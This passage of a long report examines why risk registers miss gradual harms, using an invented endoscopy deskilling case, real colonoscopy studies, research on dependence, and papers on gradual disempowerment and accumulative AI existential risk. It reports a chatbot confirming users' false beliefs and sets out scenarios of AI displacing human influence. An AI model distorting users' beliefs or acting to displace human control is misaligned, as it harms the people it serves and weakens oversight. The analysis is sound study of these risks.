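### Ownership: the harm lands elsewhere

The unit's clinical lead could own the row, since the lead manages the doctors and can change how they work. But much of the harm would fall on other people. Patients would suffer from the missed cancers, perhaps years later and in another hospital's care. Other hospitals would hire doctors from the unit who couldn't work without the software. The profession would have fewer people able to teach the skill. None of this harms the hospital much, so an owner responsible for the hospital's own objectives has little reason to act on it.

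There is some evidence that companies leave out risks of this kind. *Sustainability and enterprise risk management* (2017) compared the sustainability reports of 170 members of the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), an association of companies, with the legal filings in which they tell investors about their risks. In a sustainability report, a company lists the social and environmental issues it considers "material", meaning important enough to report. On average, only 29% of these issues also appeared as risks in the company's filing. There was no overlap at 35% of the companies and complete overlap at 8%. One company with no overlap listed nutrition, water security and biodiversity in its sustainability report, and cyber security and raw material prices in its filing.

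A company may well track a risk in its internal register that its lawyers see no need to disclose in a filing. The two documents also have different readers and different tests for what counts as material. Climate Home News' *How can companies better report on environmental risks?* includes the argument that these different tests don't convincingly explain the pattern, because companies carried labour risks over to their filings more consistently than human rights risks, although the two are often closely connected. Human rights abuses often have dates and identifiable victims, so the lack of an event can't be the main reason companies left them out. The more likely reason seems to be that the victims were outside the company, although WBCSD also found that companies struggled with newer kinds of risk in general.

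The boundary matters more when many organisations are in the same position. Suppose that 400 hospitals adopt the same software, that the doctors at each lose 15 points in five years, and that each hospital then misses one extra polyp for every week it works without the software. If one hospital's software fails for a week, one more patient goes home with an undetected polyp, and the hospital's manager can reasonably call the risk minor. But if the supplier's system fails everywhere for a week, 400 more patients go home with undetected polyps. The hospitals' emergency plans also fail, because each had planned to send urgent cases to a neighbour whose doctors have lost the same skill.

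No hospital has a row for this, and Quinn and colleagues describe merging registers only within a single enterprise. A national health body could ask all 400 hospitals for their registers, but it would receive 400 rows marked "minor" and have no valid way to add them up. If it asked for the index readings instead, it could calculate that average skill had fallen by 15 points.

### Treatment: no event to stop

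Many measures in a register are barriers that prevent an event or stop it from leading to the next one, as an email filter stops a phishing message from reaching an employee. The hospital could sensibly respond to the risk of an outage by buying a backup system so that the software fails less often. But this would also make the doctors' skill decline faster, because the outages were the only times they practised without the software.

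The engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised this way of thinking about safety for decades. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) argued that analysts who explain an accident as a chain of events have to choose where the chain starts, and that the choice is arbitrary because they could always add an earlier event. One of her examples is the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The chain could start with a worker who left out a metal disk while washing some pipes. But before that, managers had shut off refrigeration, put off maintenance, cut the workforce and changed how workers on a shift were replaced. No one had decided to make the plant dangerous. By that December, almost any slip could have caused a disaster, so if a barrier had prevented the missing disk, a different slip would have caused one.

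In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) explained why organisations drift like this. He pictured everyday work as movement within a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push people away from economic failure by asking for efficiency, and people move away from heavy workloads by looking for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures push towards the safety boundary, so people's small daily experiments steadily move work closer to it. In the endoscopy unit, leaving the software on is quicker and easier, so doctors can lose their skill without anyone deciding that they should.

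Rasmussen also noticed that people in different departments move towards the boundary together without knowing it. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, different people had made decisions about berths, truck loading, passenger numbers and the timetable. Each was trying to keep costs down, and how far each could safely go depended on what the others did.

Much of the evidence for this account comes from accident investigations, which is a weakness because official inquiries don't usually examine organisations that drifted towards the boundary and then recovered. A computer simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the drift in a variety of scenarios. This shows that the forces Rasmussen described are enough to produce drift, but not how often they do so in real organisations. Leveson and Rasmussen were also explaining accidents, in which slow causes lead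 to sudden harm. Their account fits the endoscopy unit well if the decline ends with a software failure and missed cancers. It fits less well with harms like the erosion of privacy, which may never lead to a disaster like Bhopal.

Leveson instead treats safety as a matter of control. Engineers state a constraint that the system must always satisfy, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor, and then check whether anyone can enforce it. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) defines risk by how well the controls can enforce such constraints, instead of by the probability and severity of failures. For the endoscopy unit, the constraint would be that the index must stay at 78 or above. A suitable control might be one session a week with the software off, which would add to the stock of skill even if no outage ever happened.

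Analysts who work with events and scenarios have a reasonable defence, some of it from their critics. Leveson accepted in 2004 that event chains work well for physical failures and fairly simple systems, and noted that Rasmussen himself kept them in a later model. The 2026 version of the argument extends the older methods without discarding them. It also describes a test at a fertiliser plant, where one expert team used Leveson's method and another used HAZOP, a standard way of working through every possible deviation from a plant's normal operation. The HAZOP team came up with 436 actions but missed a requirement for a gas valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The researchers still found that both methods gave useful results. The test doesn't settle which is better, because it covers only one plant and comes from an article by the inventor of one of the methods.

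### Review: a quiet year looks like success

At the end of the year, the clinical lead and the manager review the row. There have been no incidents, and the unit is finding as many polyps as ever, so they may well lower the score or close the row. Quinn and colleagues allow standing down once the danger period is over, which makes sense for a hurricane season, but the doctors' skill will drop another three points over the next year even if there are no incidents.

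Good safety design is partly why the decline in doctors' skill goes unnoticed. When a doctor and software both look for polyps, either can make up for a lapse in the other, so better software hides the doctor's decline for longer. Rasmussen observed that when one defence in such a system weakens, there is no immediate, visible effect, so the defences tend to decay under pressure to save money.

A review can also miss a slow change because nobody rechecks the original assumptions. At Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk in the Netherlands, tests had shown that a catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid workers used to warm up the reactors. According to Leveson, the catalyst's composition then changed over time, but nobody repeated the tests. Similar incidents had occurred at other Shell sites without an explosion. The operators at Moerdijk, like the designers, believed that a runaway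 reaction was impossible. In 2014 they warmed up a reactor and it exploded. Until then, a reviewer who checked each year for explosions would have found no problem. Checking whether the catalyst had changed would have given the reviewer a reason to order new tests.

### Four separate faults

The assumption that a risk must be an event accounts for only one of the four faults, the need for a trigger. The other three can also make a register miss sudden events.

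| Fault | Effect on the endoscopy row | A sudden event that the same fault can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Need for a trigger | No incident prompts anyone to write or rescore the row | Usually none, unless the event is as common as a heart attack |
| The organisation's boundary | Patients, other hospitals and the profession bear most of the harm | A factory spill that kills fish downstream but costs the factory nothing |
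| Short horizon | The manager looks only a year ahead | The collapse, in fifteen years, of a bridge that needs repairs now |
| Treating rows as independent | The manager scores lost skill and software failure separately | A flood that closes a data centre and its backup site on the same night |

If organisations stopped assuming that every harm is an event, the need for a trigger would largely disappear, though someone would still have to notice the change. The organisational boundary would remain, because a hospital could list any slow process and still leave out the harm to other hospitals.

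The short horizon would also remain. If the index fell steadily by 0.75 points a quarter, a manager looking one year ahead would not foresee it dropping below 78 until review 13, more than three years after adoption. A manager looking five years ahead could foresee it on the first day, given a good guess at the rate. WBCSD lists longer time horizons among the reasons companies handle sustainability risks badly.

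Treating rows as independent may be the least obvious fault of the four. Suppose the register also has a row for failure of the AI software, with its impact scored "minor" because the doctors can carry on by hand. The row for lost skill is also scored "minor", because the software is nearly always running. Each score assumes the other harm hasn't happened. A reader who checks one row at a time would find both scores reasonable and would miss the case in which the software fails and the doctors can't manage without it.

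Dropping the assumption that every risk is an event would help most with harms inside one organisation, such as the unit's loss of skill, provided the hospital also looked further ahead and read the two rows together. A register that covers only one hospital would still miss a loss of skill across 400 hospitals.

Kaplan's tree of scenarios handles independence well, because an analyst can let it branch on the doctors' skill as easily as on a broken valve. One branch would be "the software fails while the index is below 78". Any hospital could put this event in an ordinary register today, with a probability and a consequence. But the probability depends on the index, which changes every quarter, so someone would have to measure the doctors' skill with the software off and rescore the row each time. As Rasmussen put it, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." The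 analyst also needs an outage or some other event to attach the harm to, and there may never be one if people slowly lose influence over their government.

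## Evidence on deskilling, dependence and gradual disempowerment

The endoscopy unit and its index are invented, but researchers have measured something similar in real clinics, with conflicting results. There is less evidence on dependence, and gradual disempowerment is still a forecast.

### Four Polish clinics

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors at four Polish clinics performed colonoscopies without AI, before and after the clinics adopted it. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds a cancer or at least one adenoma (a polyp that can turn into cancer). Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

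The clinics introduced the software in late 2021 for a trial in which the examination date determined whether it was on, so doctors who were getting used to AI still worked without it on some days. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before adoption with 648 from the three months after, excluding each clinic's first 100 examinations after the software arrived. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

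Their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before.

This drop in detection would almost certainly not have appeared in an incident log. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, but they found them in 145. That is a shortfall of 39 patients in three months, or less than one a week at each clinic. Nobody knows which patients they were, because when a doctor overlooks a polyp, the patient appears to have none.

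Even a manager who checked the detection rates could have been misled. After adoption, the rate was 25.3% on days with the software on and lower on other days, so comparing the two would have made the software look helpful. Both rates were below the 28.4% recorded before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that randomised trials of these tools have the same problem, because doctors in the comparison group may be doing worse than they did before they ever used AI.

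### Other explanations for the drop

The 25.3% detection rate with AI is also a reason to doubt that lost skill explains the whole drop. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised detection by about 8 points. If only the doctors' unaided skill had changed, one would expect them to do at least as well with AI as they had before without it. They did slightly worse, although that difference could be due to chance.

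The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before adoption to 1,382 after it, including those done with AI. The later patients in the unassisted group were a little younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Budzyń and colleagues could adjust for age and sex, but for more than a third of the patients they didn't know the reason for the examination. The extra work may also have left doctors tired or rushed, and there are no data on how long they spent looking. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

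Some of the drop may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two clinics with the highest rates before adoption had the largest falls. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%.

It is also unclear how much the patients were harmed. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per colonoscopy hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. The doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous adenomas, but advanced ones are rare enough that the study could easily have failed to detect a small change.

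"Deskilling" may be the wrong word even if AI did cause the drop. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the doctors are unlikely to have changed for unrelated reasons, because the skills of such experienced people are unlikely to change much in a few months. But this also makes it less likely that AI eroded their skills in that time. They propose a mechanism closer to inattention, in which doctors who are used to help become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. People can recover from inattention much faster than from lost skill.

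### A Norwegian trial finds no lasting loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested how doctors perform after AI assistance is removed. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The Norwegian registry uses this measure because it doesn't depend on laboratory results.

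| Group | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' results barely changed, while the less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. The less experienced group also seemed to do better after the AI was removed than at the start, but this was mostly because the three doctors with the lowest initial detection rates did few of the examinations in the last phase. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors, the odds of finding polyps were almost the same in the last phase as in the first. The trial found neither deskilling nor a lasting improvement in skill.

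For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval around this null result runs from odds 24% lower than before AI to odds 12% higher. A lasting drop as large as the Polish estimate of 31% is therefore unlikely, as far as the two different measures can be compared, but a smaller drop is possible.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. This is only mildly reassuring for a hospital that never plans to switch the software off, because an outage would put its doctors in the same position as the Polish doctors.

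The trial has a weakness with the less experienced group. On average, these doctors reached the last phase about 17 months after the first. Doctors early in their careers would normally improve in that time, so AI could have held them back without their rates falling. Three of the seven doctors in this group also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection of adenomas without AI did not decline after the software arrived. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, and the others stayed about the same. Ordinary learning over the three years could have hidden some harm here too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

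Among experienced doctors, therefore, one study found an early sign of deskilling but has serious confounders, and two found no decline. These studies don't support the steady fall of 0.75 points a quarter in the invented endoscopy unit, but they don't rule it out, because the Polish and Norwegian doctors used AI for months and the unit's decline takes years.

### Skills that nobody acquires

A group can also lose a skill without any member getting worse, if newcomers never learn it. The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial at Anthropic, in which Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn a programming library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and some without. In a test soon afterwards, the developers who had used AI understood the library less well on average. Among the AI users, those who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than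 those who let it do the work.

This trial assigned the assistant at random, so it is much stronger evidence of causation than the Polish study. But it covers only one short task, so it can't show whether the developers would have caught up later, or whether the gap would matter if AI were always available. An employer's incident log would not have recorded the gap, because the developers with AI still finished their work.

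Forecasts of skill loss extend well beyond what has been measured. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, gpt-4o-mini, to generate 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong if AI agents took part in 2,078 real job tasks. The largest category was agents' mistakes, at 30.6%. The second largest, at 21.3%, was "capability erosion", which covers workers' loss of skill and of the ability to oversee the agent. In most of the erosion scenarios, the agent assisted a worker rather than replacing one.

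The 21.3% is a share of scenarios generated by a model, and it doesn't measure how many workers will lose skills. It also depends on the instructions, because the model was told to consider both technical failures and how people interact with agents. Forty-five workers rated a sample of scenarios from their own occupations at 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility, but plausible scenarios can still be rare.

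The exercise is more useful for filling in a register. La Malfa and colleagues generated scenarios partly to get around the limits of incident databases. A hospital manager who asked the same question about each of the unit's tasks would probably have listed the loss of unaided skill on the first day, but would still need to measure whether it was happening.

### Dependence

The most direct test of dependence is to take the AI away. When the Norwegian trial did this, the experienced doctors worked much as before. At the scale of a few clinics and several months, their reliance on the software was easy to reverse.

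Most other research on dependence is about emotional dependence. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab jointly published an analysis of how people use ChatGPT and a randomised trial lasting several weeks. People who used the chatbot more tended to report more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. The researchers assigned participants to different kinds of chatbot and conversation, but participants largely chose how much to use it. The link with heavy use is therefore a correlation, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

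In a 2026 study of disempowerment patterns, Anthropic used AI to search a large sample of real conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for signs that the chatbot might be distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Examples include confirming a false belief or writing a personal message that the user then sends unchanged. Severe cases were rare but became more common during the study period. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the chatbot, its users or their topics had changed.

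The study calls the disempowerment it found "potential" because a transcript can't show what happened to the person afterwards. Someone who asks an AI how to answer a partner's message may be giving up a decision, or may want a second opinion and then ignore it. The rates therefore measure how often conversations have worrying features, not how often people lose control of their lives. Users also tended to rate such conversations favourably, so a company that waited for complaints would hear about few of them.

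In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences describes an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues (2026) in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak. When the children were separated from their mothers, the robots gave them a sense of security. Jedlička adds that there is no conclusive evidence yet on whether AI replaces human relationships in the long run.

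None of this research measures the dependence that would matter most to the 400 hospitals, in which any one hospital could switch off its software but all of them could not do so together. Jedlička's example of lock-in is the width of railway tracks, which Britain settled by law in 1846. An engineer might later have preferred another width, but a railway that changed alone could no longer run its trains on its neighbours' lines. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar with AI, and compare it to needing a lawyer to deal with the courts. People could refuse AI in principle, but they would lose access to parts of public life. This is a forecast based on how other technologies spread, and no one seems to have measured how hard it would be for a whole profession to return to working without AI.

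### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues' argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't work without human labour and thought.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
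4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others more likely.
6. If all of them drift away from human interests, people could become unable to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps for ever.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms serve ordinary people because they have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. Governments similarly need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded mainly by oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A state funded mainly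 by taxes on AI companies might become less accountable for the same reason.

Their account of culture is more speculative. An ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it usually dies out with them, which has limited how harmful ideologies can become. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could survive without healthy human followers.

One objection to the fifth step is that the systems could correct one another. For example, if AI takes people's jobs, the state could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for taxes, so they would lose their economic hold over the government.

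Disempowerment could also be comfortable for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people get richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford food and energy while the economy booms by the usual measures. Throughout a period of relative disempowerment, a government department could have no incident to log, and its economic indicators might look excellent.

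Almost all of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is a forecast of what would happen if AI replaced most human work, which makes it hard to test in advance. The figures for wages and consumer spending are measurements, and the oil states are a real, if imperfect, comparison. But the share of income going to American workers has stayed near 60% for over a century, so on this measure the process had not visibly begun when they wrote.

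### A hypothesis that ends with an event

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposed a different slow route to catastrophe. In this "accumulative" version of existential risk, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society's resilience until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Kasirzadeh contrasted this with the familiar "decisive" version, in which a superintelligent AI causes a sudden disaster.

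Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. By then, fake videos have polluted public debate, criminals break into homes through smart appliances, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. (The story's numbers are not predictions.) Society still functions until an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, crash. People riot, and because they no longer trust official information, governments can't restore order. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation doesn't recover.

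The accumulative hypothesis still contains an event that an ordinary register could include. A government could write "cyberattack causes a widespread blackout", estimate its likelihood and assign it an owner. But officials would probably judge its impact from past blackouts, after which power returned and people went back to work. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the same attack is fatal because of years of damage to trust and the economy, which the register would list in other rows or not at all. Kulveit and colleagues' hypothesis is harder for a register to capture because the process they describe can run to the end without any blackout.

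Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, tried to describe several catastrophic risks as a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a bioweapon, the event is the release of a biological agent, which has a time and place. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is "AI displaces human labour", and the consequence is that humans lose autonomy. Chin uses ISO's broad definition of an event, which allows this. But Chin says that no "single defining event" causes this risk, and displacement of labour would take years and have no obvious date, so the entry gives an official little to watch for.

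Chin's historical comparison is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to cut almost $1 trillion from the value of American shares. Prices rebounded within half an hour. The switch to automated trading had taken years. This slow build-up and sudden failure fit Kasirzadeh's hypothesis quite well, but we can learn little from the example about a loss of influence that never ends in a crash.

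Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. This shows that shocks can spread fast, but not that the damage would be permanent, as the hypothesis requires. The second objection is that so many interacting harms are too complex to track or predict. Kasirzadeh accepts the complexity, treats it as a reason to build better monitoring, and calls for simulations to test the hypothesis. Until someone runs them, the 2040 story shows how such a collapse could happen but not how likely it is.

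### The critique of gradual scenarios

Jedlička criticizes both hypotheses in an August 2026 paper, mainly for assuming that people hardly react as AI advances and institutions decay. Jedlička calls this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. According to Jedlička, both accounts include only positive feedback, in which each change reinforces the next, with nothing to counteract it.

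Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could resist or redirect events. The first is interpretation. People act on what they believe about a situation, so their beliefs can change the outcome. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. The effects of AI will similarly depend on whether people come to see it as a helper or a threat, whether or not they are right.

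Beliefs can then lead to organised action. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on AI, and other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to poison training data. Jedlička expects stronger resistance if AI displaces many skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers did. People whose jobs and investments depend on the industry could form an opposing bloc of "AI-loyalists", and the two sides might come into open conflict.

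Institutions also differ between countries. The EU has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while the Communist Party closely controls how companies in China use AI. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear. People could also respond to AI in opposite ways. Some could grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others could resent being steered and rebel, which psychologists call reactance.

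A "social singularity" would be an upheaval caused by people's expectation of a technological singularity, which is a sudden leap in AI itself. The upheaval could come before the leap. If enough people believed that AI was about to take over, they might stop it, which would make the prediction false.

Jedlička concedes that the historical cases are analogies and that the paper offers no way to estimate how likely each future is. Jedlička also accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment, that a failed revolt could strengthen those already in power, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolution interrupted them. The critique is therefore best read as an argument against a smooth decline, and it leaves open whether people would eventually lose influence.

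### Possible replies

The charge that nothing pushes back is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose paper includes citizens who resist surveillance. Governments respond by watching them more closely, so the resistance makes things worse. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the slow path also zigzags to allow for local recoveries. The 2040 story includes plenty of conflict too, though most of it comes after the blackout, too late to help. Jedlička could still reasonably say that Kasirzadeh never explains why resistance fails.

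Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice gradual disempowerment and coordinate to stop it. They think companies would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion before any opposition could win. They also expect protest to lose force. A government that relies on human soldiers and police has to worry that they might refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI handled surveillance and security, the government would have less to fear from protesters.

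Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios needed them to write scripts. Jedlička's mechanisms could change the outcome if people organise while employers and governments still need their work, but strikes will do little once AI can replace those workers. The machine-breakers are an awkward precedent, since Jedlička admits that their direct impact was often short-lived.

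Differences between countries could also support either side. A cautious country might protect its citizens' influence and set an example for others. But Kulveit and colleagues expect governments that keep people in charge of defence and the economy to fall behind rivals that don't, and to come under pressure to copy them. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how large the advantage from AI is, which neither paper estimates.

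Resistance also requires people to notice what they are losing. Workers know when they have lost their jobs, and voters may notice when officials stop answering them. Patients in the Polish study knew of no loss to protest, because neither they nor their doctors could tell whose adenomas had been missed. Jedlička's mechanisms are therefore more likely to limit the visible parts of gradual disempowerment than a slow loss of skill, unless someone measures the skill and publishes the result.

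## Adapting the register: thresholds, risk indicators and lists of chronic risks

A register can record a gradual harm if someone sets a threshold and treats crossing it as the event. For example, a hospital that tests its doctors with the AI switched off can record the date they first score below 78, even though nobody can date the loss of skill itself. Thresholds are the strongest argument for keeping registers largely as they are. ISO's broad definition of an event already covers crossing a threshold, and the crossing also fits Kaplan and Garrick's triplet because the score either falls below 78 by a given date or it doesn't.

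The manager of the endoscopy unit could write the row like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk description | Doctors rely on AI software, their unaided skill index falls below 78, and patients are unsafe whenever the software is down |
| Likelihood if nobody acts | 80% within five years |
| Impact | Major |
| Owner | Clinical lead |
| Response | One session a week with the software off |
| Next review | In three months, after the next unaided test |

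### The chance of hitting the floor

The 80% comes from a standard formula. The index starts at 90, 12 points above the floor, and falls by an average of 3 points a year as the doctors get less practice. It also moves up and down randomly for other reasons, such as a good doctor leaving or a new one arriving. The standard deviation of these random changes is 2 points over one year and grows with the square root of time, so it is 4 points over four years.

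Without the random changes, the index would reach 78 after exactly four years. With them, it could get there earlier or later, and the manager needs the chance that it hits the floor at least once by a given date. Insurers have long used the same mathematics to estimate the chance that a company will run out of money. Let a be the starting distance from the floor, μ the average yearly fall, σ the standard deviation over one year and T the number of years. Then the chance is:

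P(T) = Φ((μT − a) / (σ√T)) + e^(2μa/σ²) × Φ((−μT − a) / (σ√T))

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. The first term is the chance that the index is below the floor at the end of the period. The second adds the chance that the index hit the floor earlier and then recovered.

Over three years, for example, μT − a is 9 − 12 = −3 and σ√T is about 3.46, so the first term is Φ(−0.87), or 19.3%. In the second term, e¹⁸ is about 66 million and Φ(−6.06) is about 0.67 in a billion, which adds 4.4% and brings the total to 24%.

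The table shows the result for other horizons. Its last column uses the five-point likelihood scale in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026), where 1 means a chance below 0.2% and 5 means a chance above 25%.

| Horizon | Chance that the index hits 78 | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | About 1 in 180,000 | 1 |
| 2 years | 2.3% | 3 |
| 3 years | 24% | 4 |
| 4 years | 56% | 5 |
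| 5 years | 80% | 5 |

This risk would therefore score as negligible in a register that covers the next 12 months but get the highest likelihood score in one that covers the next five years, even for the same doctors on the same day.

A manager with a 12-month horizon could still get a warning by measuring the index every year and redoing the calculation. If the index fell by exactly 3 points each year, the chance of hitting the floor within the next 12 months would be about 0.2% after one year, 9% after two and 62% after three. The warning would come later than it would with a longer horizon, and whether that matters depends on how long it takes to restore the skill. Experienced doctors might recover within months, but newcomers who never learned to search without the software would probably need longer.

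### A measure, a threshold and a long horizon

Besides a horizon of several years, this repair needs a good measure and a threshold that someone can justify. The result depends heavily on the measured trend. If the index falls by 1.5 points a year instead of 3, the five-year chance drops from 80% to 21%. If it isn't falling at all, the chance is about 0.7%. A manager can't determine from the Polish and Norwegian studies which of these trends to assume, so the unit would have to measure its own.

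The three-year chance also depends on the threshold. It would nearly double, from 24% to 45%, if care without the software became unsafe at 80 instead of 78. A hospital may be able to use an existing threshold, because professional bodies already set minimum detection rates for colonoscopy. A threshold for gradual disempowerment seems much harder to find. Statisticians can measure the share of national income that goes to workers, but nobody has shown how low it would have to fall before a government no longer needed its citizens.

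Even a well-chosen threshold misrepresents the harm somewhat. Patients are in nearly the same danger at 79 as at 77, but only the reading of 77 counts as an event. A fall from 90 to 79 uses up almost the whole safety margin without triggering anything. The manager could add earlier warning levels, perhaps at 86 and 82, but would have to justify each one, and staff might come to think that any reading above the line was fine.

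Adding a threshold also doesn't extend a register beyond the organisation that keeps it. The row above covers one hospital's doctors. A national health body would need its own row, with a threshold for the average index across all 400 hospitals.

### Risk indicators and control indicators

Risk managers call a measure like the index a key risk indicator. It represents the level of a risk and prompts action when it reaches a set value. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards against the risk are working. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) pairs the two, so that if the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator has to reach a matching threshold.

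In the endoscopy unit, the rule might be that if the index falls below 84, every doctor must do at least 20 examinations a month with the software off. The index is the risk indicator, and the number of unaided examinations is the control indicator. Skill changes slowly, so if doctors were skipping their unaided examinations, the unit would see it in the count within a month, long before it showed in the index.

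Stelling and colleagues at the AI safety organisation SaferAI looked for such pairs in the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, which explain how the companies will manage catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

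Few companies set quantitative thresholds for their risk indicators, and eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on this criterion. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (extra help that a model gives someone) without specifying how much help would count. No company scored above 10% on quantitative thresholds for the safeguards on a released model. Such a threshold could be a maximum success rate for users who try to trick the model into breaking its rules.

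OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is an exception. It is met if a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and this pace lasts for several months. The threshold is based on a sustained rate rather than a single incident, which shows that companies can put numbers on a gradual process when they consider it dangerous enough.

Most of the companies' indicators track what models can do. Ten companies scored 10% or less on monitoring external changes that affect the level of risk, and nine scored 10% or less on having a process to find new kinds of risk after release. A company could probably follow its framework fully without measuring how much its customers depend on its models.

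OpenAI and Meta also list criteria for the risks they include. A risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already present without the model) and "instantaneous or irremediable". Gradual disempowerment could qualify as irremediable, if the hypothesis is right. A loss of skill that retraining could reverse would be neither instantaneous nor irremediable. Slow harms may also not count as measurable just because nobody has tried to measure them yet.

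A threshold is only useful if the company keeps it. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for what a model could do. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them in tests of cyber skills, and the final framework, released in August, left the thresholds out. Anthropic and OpenAI had clauses that let them consider competitors' practices when judging their own safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry over time. A company that compared itself only with its rivals would not notice such a gradual decline.

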